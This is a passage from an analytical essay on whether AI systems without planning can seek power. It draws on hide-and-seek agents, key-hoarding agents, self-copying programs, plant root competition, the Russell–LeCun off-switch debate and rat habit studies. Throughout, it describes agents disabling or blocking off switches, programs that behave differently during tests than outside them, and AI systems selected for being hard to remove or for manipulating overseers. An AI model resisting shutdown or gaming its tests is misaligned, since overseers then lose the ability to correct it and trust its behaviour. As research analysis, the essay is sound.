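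The reward depends almost entirely on who can see whom. At each step, every hider gets 1 if all the hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers get the opposite. The only other term is a penalty of 10 for straying too far from the arena. The reward function has no term for boxes, ramps or locks. The first 96 of the 240 steps are a preparation phase in which the seekers can't move and nobody gets a reward, so a hider that locks a ramp during this phase gets nothing for it until later in the game.

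Six stages of behaviour appeared as the teams trained against each other:

| Stage | Behaviour | Episodes of training |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Hiders flee and seekers pursue them | From early on |
| Fort building | Hiders push boxes together and lock them | About 25 million |
| Ramp use | Seekers climb ramps into the forts | About 100 million |
| Ramp defence | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge and lock them | About 110 million |
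| Box surfing | Seekers climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the fort | About 380 million |
| Surf defence | Hiders lock all the unused boxes before building | Later still |

In a separate measurement, agents in the standard set-up took 132 million episodes, or 31.7 billion steps, to reach ramp defence. Baker and colleagues attribute the difficulty to exploration, because only a very specific series of actions with an object leads to more reward. By comparison, A2C learned to disable its off switch within a million steps.

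The agents had no built-in planner. A policy network with a memory, trained by a policy-gradient method, chose each action from what the agent could see. Such a network might still learn to plan internally, as another model-free agent did in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). A second network, the critic, was used only during training, when its predictions of future rewards helped determine which actions to reinforce. Unlike the agents, the critic could see the whole arena. When Baker and colleagues limited it to what an agent could see, agents trained with the same amount of computation never progressed beyond using ramps. Learning to lock up the ramps thus depended on predictions that the finished agents no longer had access to.

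In a variant of the game, the reward depended on food instead of visibility. Seekers gained 3 for each pellet they collected, and the hiders lost the same amount. After about 70 billion steps, the hiders learned to push the immobile seekers into a corner during the preparation phase and wall them in with boxes. Baker and colleagues had expected them to build a large fort around the food. Agents with a different reward had again taken control of the boxes and restricted their opponents, as instrumental convergence would predict. But in both games one team's gain is the other's loss, so weakening the opponents helps almost by definition, and an agent working alone would have no opponents to restrict.

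The behaviour also depended on details of the arena. When Baker and colleagues removed the interior walls and left one agent on each team, hiders carried boxes as shields and never learned to lock away ramps. In another variant, food reappeared at random within a central square, and hiders could eat it only while hidden. They learned to build a fort around the whole square when its sides were a fifth of the arena's width, but when the sides were a quarter of the width, they ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves.

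#### Mixed results on new tasks

Baker and colleagues also trained the agents further on five new tasks. Agents trained on hide-and-seek did better than both untrained agents and agents previously trained to explore on three tasks: locking a box and returning to the start, locking boxes in a hidden order, and placing boxes on marked sites. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly worse than the explorers at counting objects that had moved out of sight. They were also slightly slower than untrained agents to learn to build a shelter around a cylinder, even though this task is the most like fort building. On the two building tasks, agents from the first stage of hide-and-seek, which had never used a tool, did about as well as agents from later stages.

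These results suggest that little of the skill at controlling objects carried over. They are weaker evidence about any tendency to control objects, because the locking and building tasks reward doing so. A better test of that tendency would put trained hiders in an arena with no seekers and count how many objects they lock. If they still locked everything, that would be a habit. A test for something more general would add an unfamiliar means of control, such as a lever that closes the seekers' door, and measure whether experienced hiders learn to use it faster than newcomers do. The hiders did cope without further training when the arena had slightly more hiders, ramps or boxes than before, though only within the same game.

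### Keys that open nothing

A maze game called Keys and Chests comes closer to the first of these tests. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), which also describes the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin, reports on agents trained to collect keys and open chests. Opening a chest uses up one key and earns a reward. Picking up a key earns nothing, so keys are useful only for opening chests. The networks had no memory and chose each action from the current image, so they were reactive in the strictest sense.

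Langosco and colleagues trained agents on a game in which they earned reward by opening chests with keys. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth fetching. They then tested the agents with twice as many keys as chests. The agents typically went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys could never be used and the detour delayed the reward. Sometimes an agent spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it had already collected.

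The agents hoarded keys even when they had enough to open every chest. This shows that training can lead a reactive system to pursue a resource that no one rewarded directly. But the surplus keys are not power on the behavioural definition, because an agent facing three chests can do nothing with six keys that it couldn't do with three. An agent that sought power in general would have stopped at three keys. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agents learned to value keys because keys are easier to get than opened chests and were correlated with reward during training.

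Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, rebuilt the game as a gridworld and measured how many training levels need surplus keys to prevent the hoarding. Most of their training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, while the test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. They mixed levels like the test ones into training in varying proportions. With ordinary training, the agents kept collecting too many keys until these made up about 10% of the training levels. For comparison, Langosco and colleagues had found that randomly placing the coin in 2% of levels greatly improved the CoinRun agent.

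They also tried letting an adversary choose the training levels. The adversary tends to select levels with high regret, which is the gap between the best possible reward and the reward the agent gets. Suppose each chest is worth 1 and an agent spends so long on keys that it opens only one of three chests. Its regret is 3 − 1 = 2, so the adversary will present more levels like that one. With exact figures for the best possible reward, their most flexible adversary prevented hoarding even when surplus levels were extremely rare in the original mix. In practice, researchers usually have to estimate the best possible reward from the agent's own best attempt. If the agent has never opened more than one chest, its estimated regret is 1 − 1 = 0 and the level appears to be solved. With these estimates, the same adversary did worse than ordinary training.

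In a similar experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents collected apples in a world with monsters and could protect themselves by picking up shields, which destroyed a monster on contact. When tested in 200-step episodes, agents trained on 25-step episodes collected more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost like those trained on 200-step episodes, because they had experienced periods with no monsters left. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), useless keys distracted a language-model agent, perhaps because keys often lead to progress in games.

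In both games, agents hoarded less when they were trained on a wider range of situations. This suggests that they had learned when a particular item was useful but had overgeneralized. This kind of hoarding is therefore most likely where training never included a surplus.

### Agents rewarded for having options

*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) measures how model-free agents manage resources over long periods. The agents had a memory but no explicit model of the world, and had to find food and water in scattered patches. They explored first and later returned directly to patches they had visited, without having a list of locations. Trained agents ate about once every 95 steps and drank about three times as often. They sustained themselves at these rates, but the rates don't show that they gathered more than they needed.

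Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, did find agents accumulating resources, but they had rewarded the agents for keeping options open. Their measure is *empowerment*, which is roughly how many different outcomes an agent can reliably bring about from a given state. Let Z be a skill chosen at random from the agent's repertoire and S₊ a later state. The empowerment of state s is

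E(s) = max I(Z; S₊ | s)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that the later state reveals about which skill the agent used, and the maximum is over possible repertoires. If an agent has four equally likely skills that lead to four distinguishable outcomes, its empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If all four lead to the same place, it is zero, and it is also zero for a dead agent. Unlike Turner and colleagues' POWER, this measure doesn't require a distribution of reward functions.

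Ji and colleagues trained one policy to perform varied skills and another to reach states from which those skills lead to many different outcomes. Both used a form of Q-learning in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. After a billion steps, the agents consistently unlocked 7 or 8 of the game's 22 achievements, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier method that explores without rewards from the game. They collected wood and saplings, built a crafting table, made tools and fought off zombies. Early in training, one agent built a shelter from plants and crafting tables.

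Reactive policies can evidently learn a fairly long series of resource-gathering steps. During training, the program copied game positions and ran fresh skills from each to test where they led, but the finished policies choose actions without such trials. The result doesn't confirm instrumental convergence, however, because having options was the agents' final goal and not a means to something else. The same study includes a more relevant comparison, in which agents that got a reward of 1 for every step they stayed alive learned to survive but not to do the more complex crafting. Rewarding survival was therefore not enough to make agents accumulate tools in this game.

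What the empowered agents gathered also depended on what the researchers counted as an outcome. In Crafter, Ji and colleagues counted only the contents of the agent's inventory, which almost guaranteed some interest in collecting items. They left out health and hunger because an agent could have gained empowerment from skills such as making itself ill. They also tested a simulated four-legged robot in an arena with a ball. When every feature of the robot and ball counted, the robot walked to the middle of the arena, where it could go in any direction, but when only the ball's position counted, it walked to the ball and stayed close to it.

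Researchers could use the same measure to test the thesis itself. They would train separate agents in Crafter on many unrelated rewards, such as reaching a particular place, planting saplings or collecting stone, and track each agent's estimated empowerment over a game without rewarding empowerment. If instrumental convergence holds, empowerment should rise for most of these agents before they turn to their particular tasks. Moving the agents to a world with different materials would then test whether they had learned anything more general than which items to pick up.

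## Organisms and programs that compete for resources without foresight

The agents in hide-and-seek and Crafter learned from rewards that researchers had written. Natural selection has no designer or foresight, yet nearly every organism it has produced gathers resources, and most of them have no nervous system to plan with. So a process without foresight can produce resource-seeking in organisms that also lack it. How much this implies about trained systems depends on how closely training resembles natural selection.

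### Soybeans with and without neighbours

Material that a plant puts into roots can't go into seeds. When a plant has soil to itself, its new roots soon compete mainly with its own older ones. In shared soil, some of what a new root takes up would otherwise have gone to a neighbour, so the plant can benefit from growing roots that add little to the two plants' total uptake. If both plants do this, both end up with more root and less seed than if neither had. Ecologists call this a tragedy of the commons, after Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay about herdsmen who each keep adding animals to a shared pasture.

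Gersani, Brown and colleagues (2001), in *Tragedy of the commons as a result of root competition*, tested the idea on soybeans in a glasshouse. Some plants ("owners") each had their own soil. Others grew in pairs that shared twice as much soil and nutrients, so the amount per plant was the same. The sharers grew 85% more root by weight, while the owners produced 30% more seed:

| | Owners | Sharers |
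|---|---|---|
| Pods per plant | 8.70 | 7.66 |
| Seeds per pod | 1.87 | 1.72 |
| Weight of a seed | 0.205 g | 0.195 g |
| Seed per plant (product of the above) | 3.34 g | 2.57 g |

The plants' total weight didn't differ between the groups, so the sharers had put into roots what the owners put into seed.

The ecologist Ciro Cabal (2022), in *Root tragedy of the commons*, reconstructs the model behind the experiment. A plant's net gain is

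(u / x) × H(x) − C(u)

where u is the plant's own root, x is all the root in the soil, H(x) is the total uptake and C(u) is the cost of the plant's roots. For one pot, Cabal uses H(x) = 1.2 × (1 − e^(−x/4)), which levels off as roots fill the soil, and C(u) = 0.025u² + 0.025u. Two pots with the same density of root yield twice as much.

An owner does best with 2.62 units of root, at which point further root brings in 0.156 per unit and uses up the same amount. If two sharers also have 2.62 units each, further root still adds only 0.156 per unit to their total uptake, but their average uptake per unit of root is 0.220. A plant with half the roots gets a return halfway between these figures, 0.188, which is more than the root uses up, so it keeps growing. The two sharers stop at 3.02 units each, and ten plants in common soil would stop at 3.40. By these formulas, the net gain per plant falls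 from 0.340 for owners to 0.333 for pairs and 0.313 for groups of ten. (Cabal prints 0.233 and 0.203 for the last two, which the formulas don't yield.) With these parameters, the model correctly predicts that sharers grow more root than owners, but the increase for pairs is only 15%, far less than in the real soybeans.

In the model, a plant does not need to detect its neighbour, because it responds only to what its own roots bring in. Similarly, a herdsman can find that adding one more animal is profitable without working out the effect on the pasture. Cabal argues that restraint is harder to produce, because a plant would need information about how well its neighbour's roots are doing to find the best amount of root for the group.

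### The neighbour or the larger pot

Each plant that shared soil with a neighbour could spread its roots through twice as much soil as a plant with its own, even though it had to share the nutrients. Semchenko, Hutchings and John (2007, *Challenging the tragedy of the commons in root competition*) objected that such experiments confuse the effect of a neighbour with the effect of soil volume, since the plants that shared may simply have grown into the extra space.

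In *No neighbour-induced increase in root growth of soybean and sunflower*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021) tried to hold everything but the neighbour constant. They grew two plants in each pot, each in its own 4.5-litre compartment. A plastic film completely separated the compartments in half of the pots, while a fine nylon mesh in the rest kept the roots apart but let water and nutrients through. With 48 plants of each species, they found no difference in the soybeans' roots or seeds. The sunflowers with a mesh grew, if anything, slightly less root. Chen and colleagues suggest that the larger soil volume may explain part of the original result. They also suggest that their soybean variety may behave differently, or that nutrients may move through a mesh too slowly for real competition.

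Cabal thinks the mesh removes the neighbour's effect on nutrients, which is what matters. Two similar plants deplete the nutrients on both sides equally, so little should flow across. A mesh can still show whether plants react to chemicals from a neighbour's roots, and the soybeans apparently didn't. Cabal concludes that soybeans overgrow their roots in response to the state of the soil, not to the neighbour itself. On volume, he points out that two owners have the same two pots between them as two sharers, and that the owners serve to show how much root per pot is most productive.

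That reply shows why the extra root in the shared pots is wasteful, but it doesn't show that depletion caused it. A plant that responded only to space would overfill a shared pot too. To help test the cause, Cabal proposes growing plants alone in soil that loses nutrients at different rates. If faster loss leads to more root, then depletion can trigger the response without a neighbour or a larger pot.

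Peppers provide better evidence that plants adjust to depletion. In *The exploitative segregation of plant roots*, Cabal, Martínez-García and colleagues (2020) built a model that predicts where a plant will put its roots, and found that greenhouse pepper plants reacted to neighbours as predicted. According to Princeton University's *How plants compete for underground real estate affects climate change*, the model predicts that a plant with a neighbour on one side will shorten its roots on that side and grow more of them directly below its stem.

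Not all plants overgrow their roots when they have neighbours. Chen and colleagues list oats, wild pansy, big bluestem and field mustard as species that match their roots to the available nutrients whether or not they have neighbours. Studies of peas, common beans and soybeans have found both responses. So selection doesn't reliably produce plants that overgrow their roots, even where resources are scarce and rivals are close.

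### Programs that copy themselves

*Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which competition for space arose among programs that began as random bytes. The experiment started with 131,072 programs of 64 bytes each. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, which move pointers, change a byte, copy a byte or loop. In each epoch, the computer paired programs at random, joined each pair end to end, ran the result for at most 8,192 steps and split it again. Nothing scored the programs, and their number never changed. But a program could overwrite its partner, because the two shared memory while they ran.

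A program that copies itself onto its partner leaves two copies, each of which can do the same to its next partner. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues detected takeovers by compressing the whole memory, since many copies of one program compress much better than random bytes. They ran each set-up 1,000 times:

| Set-up | Runs with a takeover |
|---|---|
| Random start, 16,000 epochs, 0.024% mutation rate | 40% |
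| Random start, 16,000 epochs, no mutation, fixed pairings | About 50% |
| Random start, 128 epochs | 0.3% |
| One hand-written copier added, 128 epochs | 22% |

The short runs suggest that a successful copier is rarely present at the start. The last row shows that most lone copiers fail even when their code works. For example, a copier is the second program in its pair half the time, and the first program's code may destroy it.

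Whether copiers arose on their own depended heavily on the programming language. In a version of Forth in which a single byte can copy itself, copiers took over almost every run within 1,000 epochs. In SUBLEQ, a language with one instruction, the shortest copier the researchers could write was 60 bytes long, and none arose in billions of executions. None arose in a variant of SUBLEQ that allowed a 25-byte copier either. When the researchers added a copier by hand, it often took over in both SUBLEQ and the variant.

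Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that copiers arise mainly because programs modify themselves and each other. A follow-up from the same Google team weakens that conclusion. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, tested programs directly for copying instead of waiting for copiers to take over. Interacting programs took 5 million tests on average to produce their first copier. Uniformly random strings took 29 million, but random strings in which half the bytes were instructions took only 450,000. Interaction is therefore not an especially good way to find a copier, although a copier needs it to spread.

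A program that copies itself until it fills the memory is a clear example of resource-seeking without planning. It is a poor example of power-seeking, though, because it can use the memory only to make more copies of itself.

### When somebody else does the copying

When self-copying programs fill a computer's memory, selection depends only on whether they persist. Training selects networks for whatever the designer scores, and a network that scores well doesn't need to preserve itself, because engineers store and copy its weights. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that helps separate these two kinds of selection.

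The experiment started with 524,288 random 32-byte programs, divided into 32 groups that were each given a polynomial to compute. A program that got three test inputs right interacted with a partner with a probability of up to 1, and one that failed did so with a probability of 0.3. Success gave a program more chances to copy itself, but the program still had to do the copying.

The first copiers to spread used all 32 bytes for copying. They overwrote programs that could calculate but couldn't copy, so the number of solved polynomials fell. Later, a copier that needed as few as four bytes took over, which left room for calculation, and the number of solved polynomials rose. In another version, Cicala and colleagues made the system itself copy one program over the other. Programs then needed no copying code, and they solved more of the hard polynomials.

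Training is like this last version, so self-copying programs are weak evidence that trained systems will try to persist. The soybeans are a better comparison. Natural selection favors extra root growth only if it helps a plant leave more offspring than its rivals. Similarly, some agents in the off-switch gridworld learned to press a button that earned no points itself.

The plants also show how much the selection criterion matters. *Biomass Allocation Responses to Root Interactions in Wheat Cultivars* calls root growth in response to neighbours "selfish" because it can benefit a plant while lowering the population's yield. Breeders may reward this growth if they keep seed from the most productive individual plants, but will tend to remove it if they compare whole plots. Cabal suggests comparing crops with their wild relatives, expecting breeding to have weakened such behaviour, although the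 soybeans that overgrew their roots were themselves a crop bred for seed.

A score may also affect behavior only where the designer applies it. Cicala and colleagues made a successful program less likely to interact if it ran for a long time during the test, but they did not penalize running time when programs were paired. In a minority of runs, programs evolved that stopped early in the test but kept running in a pair. They did so by checking a memory location that usually held a non-zero input during tests and always held zero otherwise. Like the table that was honest only in simulation, these programs contained no representation of a test.

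### LeCun and Russell on survival instincts

In their well-known Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Tony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that natural selection gave organisms survival instincts. AI systems did not evolve this way, so they conclude that in AI "intelligence and survival are decoupled" and that machines will serve whatever goals people set. They add that intelligence doesn't produce a drive to dominate even in animals. Orangutans are among the most intelligent animals, but they are largely solitary, and the females don't seek dominance.

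*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces a public discussion in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied by describing a Markov decision process where a robot's only reward is for fetching coffee. There is some probability, "however small", that a person will switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The optimal policy is to press the button, though nobody gave the robot a survival instinct.

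If the coffee is worth 1 and the probability of being switched off is p, going straight for the coffee is worth 1 − p and pressing the button first is worth 1, so pressing is better for any p above zero. This assumes that pressing causes no delay and carries no penalty. If pressing takes a time step, as the delivery robot's trolley did, and γ is 0.9, the robot should press only if p is above 10%. If there is no delay but the designer subtracts a penalty c for pressing, the robot should press only if c is smaller than p.

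LeCun mainly answered, in effect, that designers would include the penalty. He argued that only very foolish people would build a powerful machine without safeguards in its objective, or without a way to add new ones when problems appeared. He pointed out that Facebook, his employer, had stopped maximising clicks several years before. Russell took this as support for his own side, because a capable company had given a powerful system the wrong objective to begin with.

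Russell's result concerns the optimal policy, but a reactive robot, which doesn't plan, will learn to press the button only if it meets the person and the button during training. His argument therefore doesn't show that every coffee-fetching machine will defend itself. Geoffrey Hinton's version is narrower still. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026), he attributes the insight to any sufficiently intelligent agent that "has the ability to create subgoals", which a reactive system lacks.

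LeCun's other reassurances are weaker for reactive systems than for planners. He said that the robot's self-preservation would disappear once it had delivered the coffee. That is true of a planner that has no further reason to stay on, but the agents in Keys and Chests kept collecting keys long after they had enough. A coffee robot whose training runs always ended at delivery might likewise keep pressing the button afterwards. LeCun also said that instrumental subgoals drive behaviour much more weakly than hardwired objectives. A reactive policy has no such ranking, because "press the button" and "pick up the cup" are both learned responses whose strength depends on training.

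### Selection among AI systems

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI systems will undergo natural selection, which LeCun and Zador assume they don't. Selection needs variation, some retention of traits between generations, and differences in how well variants spread. Companies will adapt AI agents to many uses, copy the designs that succeed and abandon the rest. Hendrycks expects this to favour agents with weak constraints, because an agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it. It would also favour agents that gain influence and are hard to switch off, for instance because power grids or financial systems depend on them.

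In Hendrycks's story, many of these agents manipulate their overseers on purpose, which requires something like planning, but the selection argument doesn't depend on planning. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which Hendrycks co-wrote, calls a trait selfish if it expands AI's influence at people's expense, even if the system doesn't know what a human is. This definition is broad enough to include a spreadsheet that put bookkeepers out of work.

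Suppose 5% of the AI systems in an industry are awkward to remove because other software has come to depend on them. At each annual review, companies replace 20% of the ordinary systems but only 10% of the awkward ones, and they choose replacements by copying systems still in use. The ratio of awkward to ordinary systems then grows by a factor of 0.9/0.8 = 1.125 per review. About 15% of the systems are awkward to remove after 10 reviews, and 95% are after 50. None of the systems needs to do anything to cause this. Hendrycks expects AI generations to become very short, and if reviews were monthly, 50 of them would take about four years instead of 50.

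The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)*, replies that the evolution of AI today looks more like the domestication of animals. People decide which systems "reproduce", and they choose friendly and obedient ones. In the example, the awkward systems would become rarer if companies disliked dependence enough to replace 25% of them at each review. The domestication argument is convincing for traits that buyers notice and dislike, but less so for dependence that builds up without anyone choosing it, or for traits that please buyers. Boudry himself says that the obedience people have selected for in ChatGPT and other language models extends to obsequiousness.

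## The objection that systems without planning cannot reach far enough

Software that is awkward to remove can spread through an industry without planning anything. But people who worry about power-seeking AI usually have something more dramatic in mind, such as a system that takes control from people who are trying to keep it. Many of them doubt that a system could do this without planning. Their doubt is about *reach*, meaning how long a chain of actions, and how unfamiliar a situation, a system can handle while still achieving its ends. Set out in steps, the argument goes:

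1. To take control from people, a system needs a long sequence of actions, many of them unlike anything it did in training.
2. The sequence has to work the first time, while people notice and respond.
3. A reactive policy repeats behaviour that training reinforced, in situations like those where training reinforced it.
4. So a reactive policy will not produce such a sequence.

If this objection is right, the delivery robot will still cover its switch, but there is little reason to fear anything much worse from it. Having to succeed the first time is hard for a learned policy, because learning normally involves many failures. The hide-and-seek agents needed over 100 million episodes to learn to lock up the ramps. Even a policy that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). A planner also makes mistakes, but it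 can work out a new route from wherever they leave it.

### Doubts about mesa-controllers

Demski wrote in 2020 that mesa-controllers "sound like they may not be a huge concern", because they don't use a model of the world to optimise strategically. Evan Hubinger took a similar view in an online discussion with the researcher Matthew Barnett. He accepted that a system without search could competently do the wrong thing in a simple environment. But he thought that capabilities robust enough to be seriously dangerous would probably need optimisation, though he said he was quite uncertain.

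One of Hubinger's co-authors on *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which introduced the term "mesa-optimizer", suggested that a system that searches will still pick an output that scores well on its objective when it gets a very different input. A controller may stop working. The co-author had little confidence in this argument, since a controller might behave coherently over a very wide range of inputs. The co-author also thought that simple functions could steer a rocket to a given target, but would be surprised if they could also choose a good target and evade countermeasures.

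Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, offer a simple model of when search is worth having. Suppose a system will face N kinds of situation, and each needs a completely different policy. Training has a budget of P bits of "optimization power", where one bit is enough to halve the set of policies under consideration. If training spends everything on tuning the system's responses, each situation gets P/N bits. Alternatively, training can spend f(x) bits on producing a system that searches, which then contributes x bits of its own in whatever situation it meets. The total for each situation is

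(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose P is 1,000 bits, and it takes 500 of them to produce a search that adds 20 bits in each kind of situation. With 10 kinds of situation, tuning alone gives each kind 100 bits, and the searching system gives it 50 + 20 = 70. With 1,000 kinds, tuning alone gives each kind 1 bit, and the searching system gives it 0.5 + 20 = 20.5. The two methods give the same result at 25 kinds.

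According to Hubinger and colleagues, plants behave much more simply than animals with nervous systems because evolution had to tune the plants' responses directly for every environment they might grow in. Daniel Kokotajlo made a similar point by asking why humans evolved to search over possible actions if bundles of heuristics work just as well in complex environments.

The model makes the strong assumption that no two kinds of situation have anything in common. One reader pointed out that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, did well on many different tasks with a single policy of predicting text. If a thousand situations require mostly the same skills, training can tune those skills once, and the system can use them in every situation. So a reactive system's reach depends on how much an unfamiliar situation has in common with the ones in training, which can't be determined from the number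 of situations.

### Pressing a lever for unwanted food

The claim that reactive policies repeat what training reinforced makes them sound like creatures of habit. Psychologists have a standard test for habits, called outcome devaluation. Drummond and Niv (2024), in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, describe how it works in rats:

1. Researchers train hungry rats to press a lever for food. Some rats get moderate training, such as four daily sessions, and others get extensive training, such as 15.
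2. Away from the lever, the researchers make the food unattractive. For example, they let the rats eat it and then inject them with lithium chloride, which makes them feel ill.
3. The researchers return the rats to the lever and count how often they press it. Pressing no longer delivers any food, so the rats can't learn during the test that it now leads to something unpleasant.

*A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* explains that a control group goes through the second step with a food that the researchers didn't use in training. This group shows how much rats would press if they still wanted the training food.

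If a rat presses a lever because it expects food and wants it, it should press less once it no longer wants the food. Moderately trained rats do, but extensively trained rats keep pressing. Psychologists call the first behaviour goal-directed and the second habitual. The two seem to depend on different parts of the brain. Damage to the dorsolateral striatum makes extensively trained rats sensitive to the food's value again, while damage to the prelimbic cortex makes moderately trained rats insensitive to it.

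Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, found the same pattern in 27 mice that pressed a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. After the same introductory training, some mice spent two days on the final schedule and others seven. Before one test, the mice could drink as much as they liked of the flavour they had worked for. Before the other, they got the alternative flavour. Manusky and colleagues then calculated

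presses after drinking the earned flavour ÷ total presses in both tests

A mouse that pressed 20 times in the first test and 60 times in the second would score 0.25, and a mouse that pressed equally often in both would score 0.5. The briefly trained mice pressed much less when they had just had their fill of the earned flavour. The overtrained mice showed no significant difference between the tests.

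In a further test, the drink arrived every 20 seconds as long as the mouse did not press, and each press restarted the 20 seconds. The overtrained mice pressed more than the others out of habit, even though this got them fewer of the drinks that had created the habit.

### When habits take over

*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) explains the rats' behaviour with two ways of valuing an action, caching and tree search, which correspond closely to the two delivery robots. Caching stores a number for how much reward the action tends to lead to, like an entry in the second robot's table. The number doesn't record which food the reward was, so it stays the same when the rat goes off that food. Tree search, which the first robot uses, predicts the consequences of each action step by step when the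 choice comes up, so it takes account of the food's new value at once.

On their theory, the brain computes both estimates and acts on whichever is less uncertain. Tree search makes better use of limited experience, because it can immediately apply a new fact to every decision the fact affects. But a brain has limited computing capacity, so each further search step adds error. Caching needs many repetitions, but looking up a stored number adds almost no error.

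Suppose that after long training the cached values of two actions both have a variance of 0.015. The tree's estimate has a variance of 0.01 for an action one step from the food and 0.02 for an action two steps away. The rat then plans the nearer action and performs the more distant one out of habit. Simulations by Daw and colleagues reproduced the main results from the experiments:

| Circumstances | Which tends to govern | Why |
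|---|---|---|
| Moderate training | Planning | Tree search needs less experience |
| Extensive training, one action and one reward | Habit | The cached value has become reliable |
| Extensive training, two actions with different rewards | Planning | Each cached value has had less experience behind it |
| Extensive training, action close to the reward | Planning | The search is short |

Daw and colleagues concede that the evidence for the last row is weaker than for the others.

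The amount of training may matter only indirectly. Dickinson attributed habits to an overtrained animal no longer experiencing a link between how much it presses the lever and how much food it gets. Similarly, once the delivery robot pushes the trolley on every run, it no longer finds out what happens when it doesn't.

Evidence from people is less clear. *A Sequential Sampling Approach* lists the devaluation effect as repeatedly replicated in animals and humans. But Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, report that three studies failed to replicate the main human experiment, in which volunteers ate one of two snacks until they were sick of it. Some volunteers may have kept working for the snack because they wanted it for later. The researchers therefore used money and turned one of the two rewards into a loss. Among 107 students, those who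 trained for three days were no more habitual than those who trained for one, and most were goal-directed. Apparent habits were more common among people who had misunderstood the instructions about the loss.

This warning also applies to testing AI systems in the same way. A system that keeps gathering a resource may be acting from habit, or it may be planning to use the resource for something the experimenters haven't thought of. Experimenters could also mistake a reactive policy for a planner. If the policy was trained both when its reward was valuable and when it wasn't, it could learn to stop in the second case, provided it could observe which case it was in. The test can therefore reveal a lack of planning only if the system never encountered that change in value during training.

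### After power has stopped being useful

In another experiment that Drummond and Niv describe, Bernard Balleine and colleagues trained hungry rats to press a lever and then pull a chain to get food. When tested after eating their fill, the rats kept pressing the lever but pulled the chain much less. According to Daw and colleagues' theory, this is because the lever press is further from the food in the sequence.

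Acquiring power is usually more like pressing the lever than pulling the chain, since it happens early and its benefits come only later. So a system with both kinds of control might well gather power by habit and plan how to use it. Such a system would keep acquiring money or access that it no longer used. The Keys and Chests agents did something similar when they collected keys for chests that didn't exist.

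The delivery robot shows how long this might last. Suppose its table says that pushing the trolley is worth 0.9 and driving past the uncovered switch is worth 0.5, and that the engineers then stop rewarding deliveries. A planner with the new rewards would leave the trolley alone from the next run, because there is no longer anything to gain. The table has to unlearn its old values. With a learning rate of 0.1, the entry for pushing after n unrewarded runs is

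0.9ⁿ × (0.9 + 0.1n)

which first falls below 0.5 when n is 15. The robot therefore blocks the switch 15 more times for no reason, leaving aside any random moves. If the engineers had already turned learning off, as they normally do before they put a system to work, it would block the switch forever.

People could easily defeat this robot by moving the switch, but they couldn't rely on it to stop on its own. The experiments on habits support the objection in this respect, since they show learned behaviour continuing after the circumstances that justified it have changed. However, a lever press is one action in one place, whereas a large neural network may have learned responses to far more varied situations. The replies to the objection mostly concern systems of that kind.

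### Barnett's switch-case agent

Barnett described an agent that repeatedly checks which state the world is in and carries out the action sequence listed for that state, as in what programmers call a switch statement. His example is a simulated lunar lander that trained only on landing pads painted red. If red ground is to one side, the agent adjusts its two thrusters to steer that way, and if it is directly below, the agent descends. If someone paints a crater red and the real pad blue, the agent will land skilfully in the crater.

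The lander isn't very capable, but Barnett argued that an agent with the same structure could be. An entry in its list could call a powerful subroutine, such as one that proves a theorem or computes the fastest route to Paris. The agent would then be highly competent, although its outer loop would still just match states to responses.

Kokotajlo objected that computing the fastest route to Paris involves search. He imagined an agent with one rule for crying when in pain, another for grinning at an attractive mate, and a third that handles everything else by searching for the action that will produce the most grandchildren. The first two rules hardly make it a different sort of agent. Kokotajlo withdrew the objection when he realised that Barnett had allowed search in the subroutines. Barnett argued that the fault could be in the outer loop, which does not search.

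Hubinger thought the agent was still an optimiser, with an objective that depends on the state. Barnett replied that one can describe anything this way. We could say a calculator has the objective of displaying whatever its program makes it display, but we would learn nothing about the calculator that we couldn't learn from the program.

Kokotajlo's objection is still a good reason not to use this agent as an example of reach without planning, because a subroutine that compares routes is planning. But the subroutine doesn't have to compare anything that concerns power. Suppose engineers give the second delivery robot a route planner and leave its rule about the trolley unchanged. The robot can now find its way through a building it has never seen, and it will cover any switch that has a trolley beside it. The planner lets the robot seek power in new places, but the power-seeking itself comes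 from the rule, and no part of the robot evaluates what power is useful for.

So Barnett's reply counters the premise about repetition for systems that combine learned rules with planning tools, but only when they use familiar ways of gaining power in unfamiliar places. If the new building has no trolleys, the robot needs a new way to stay on, and it won't find one unless some rule sets the planner to work on that problem. The robot would then be planning to stay on, which the usual argument already covers.

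### Heuristics and the hash game

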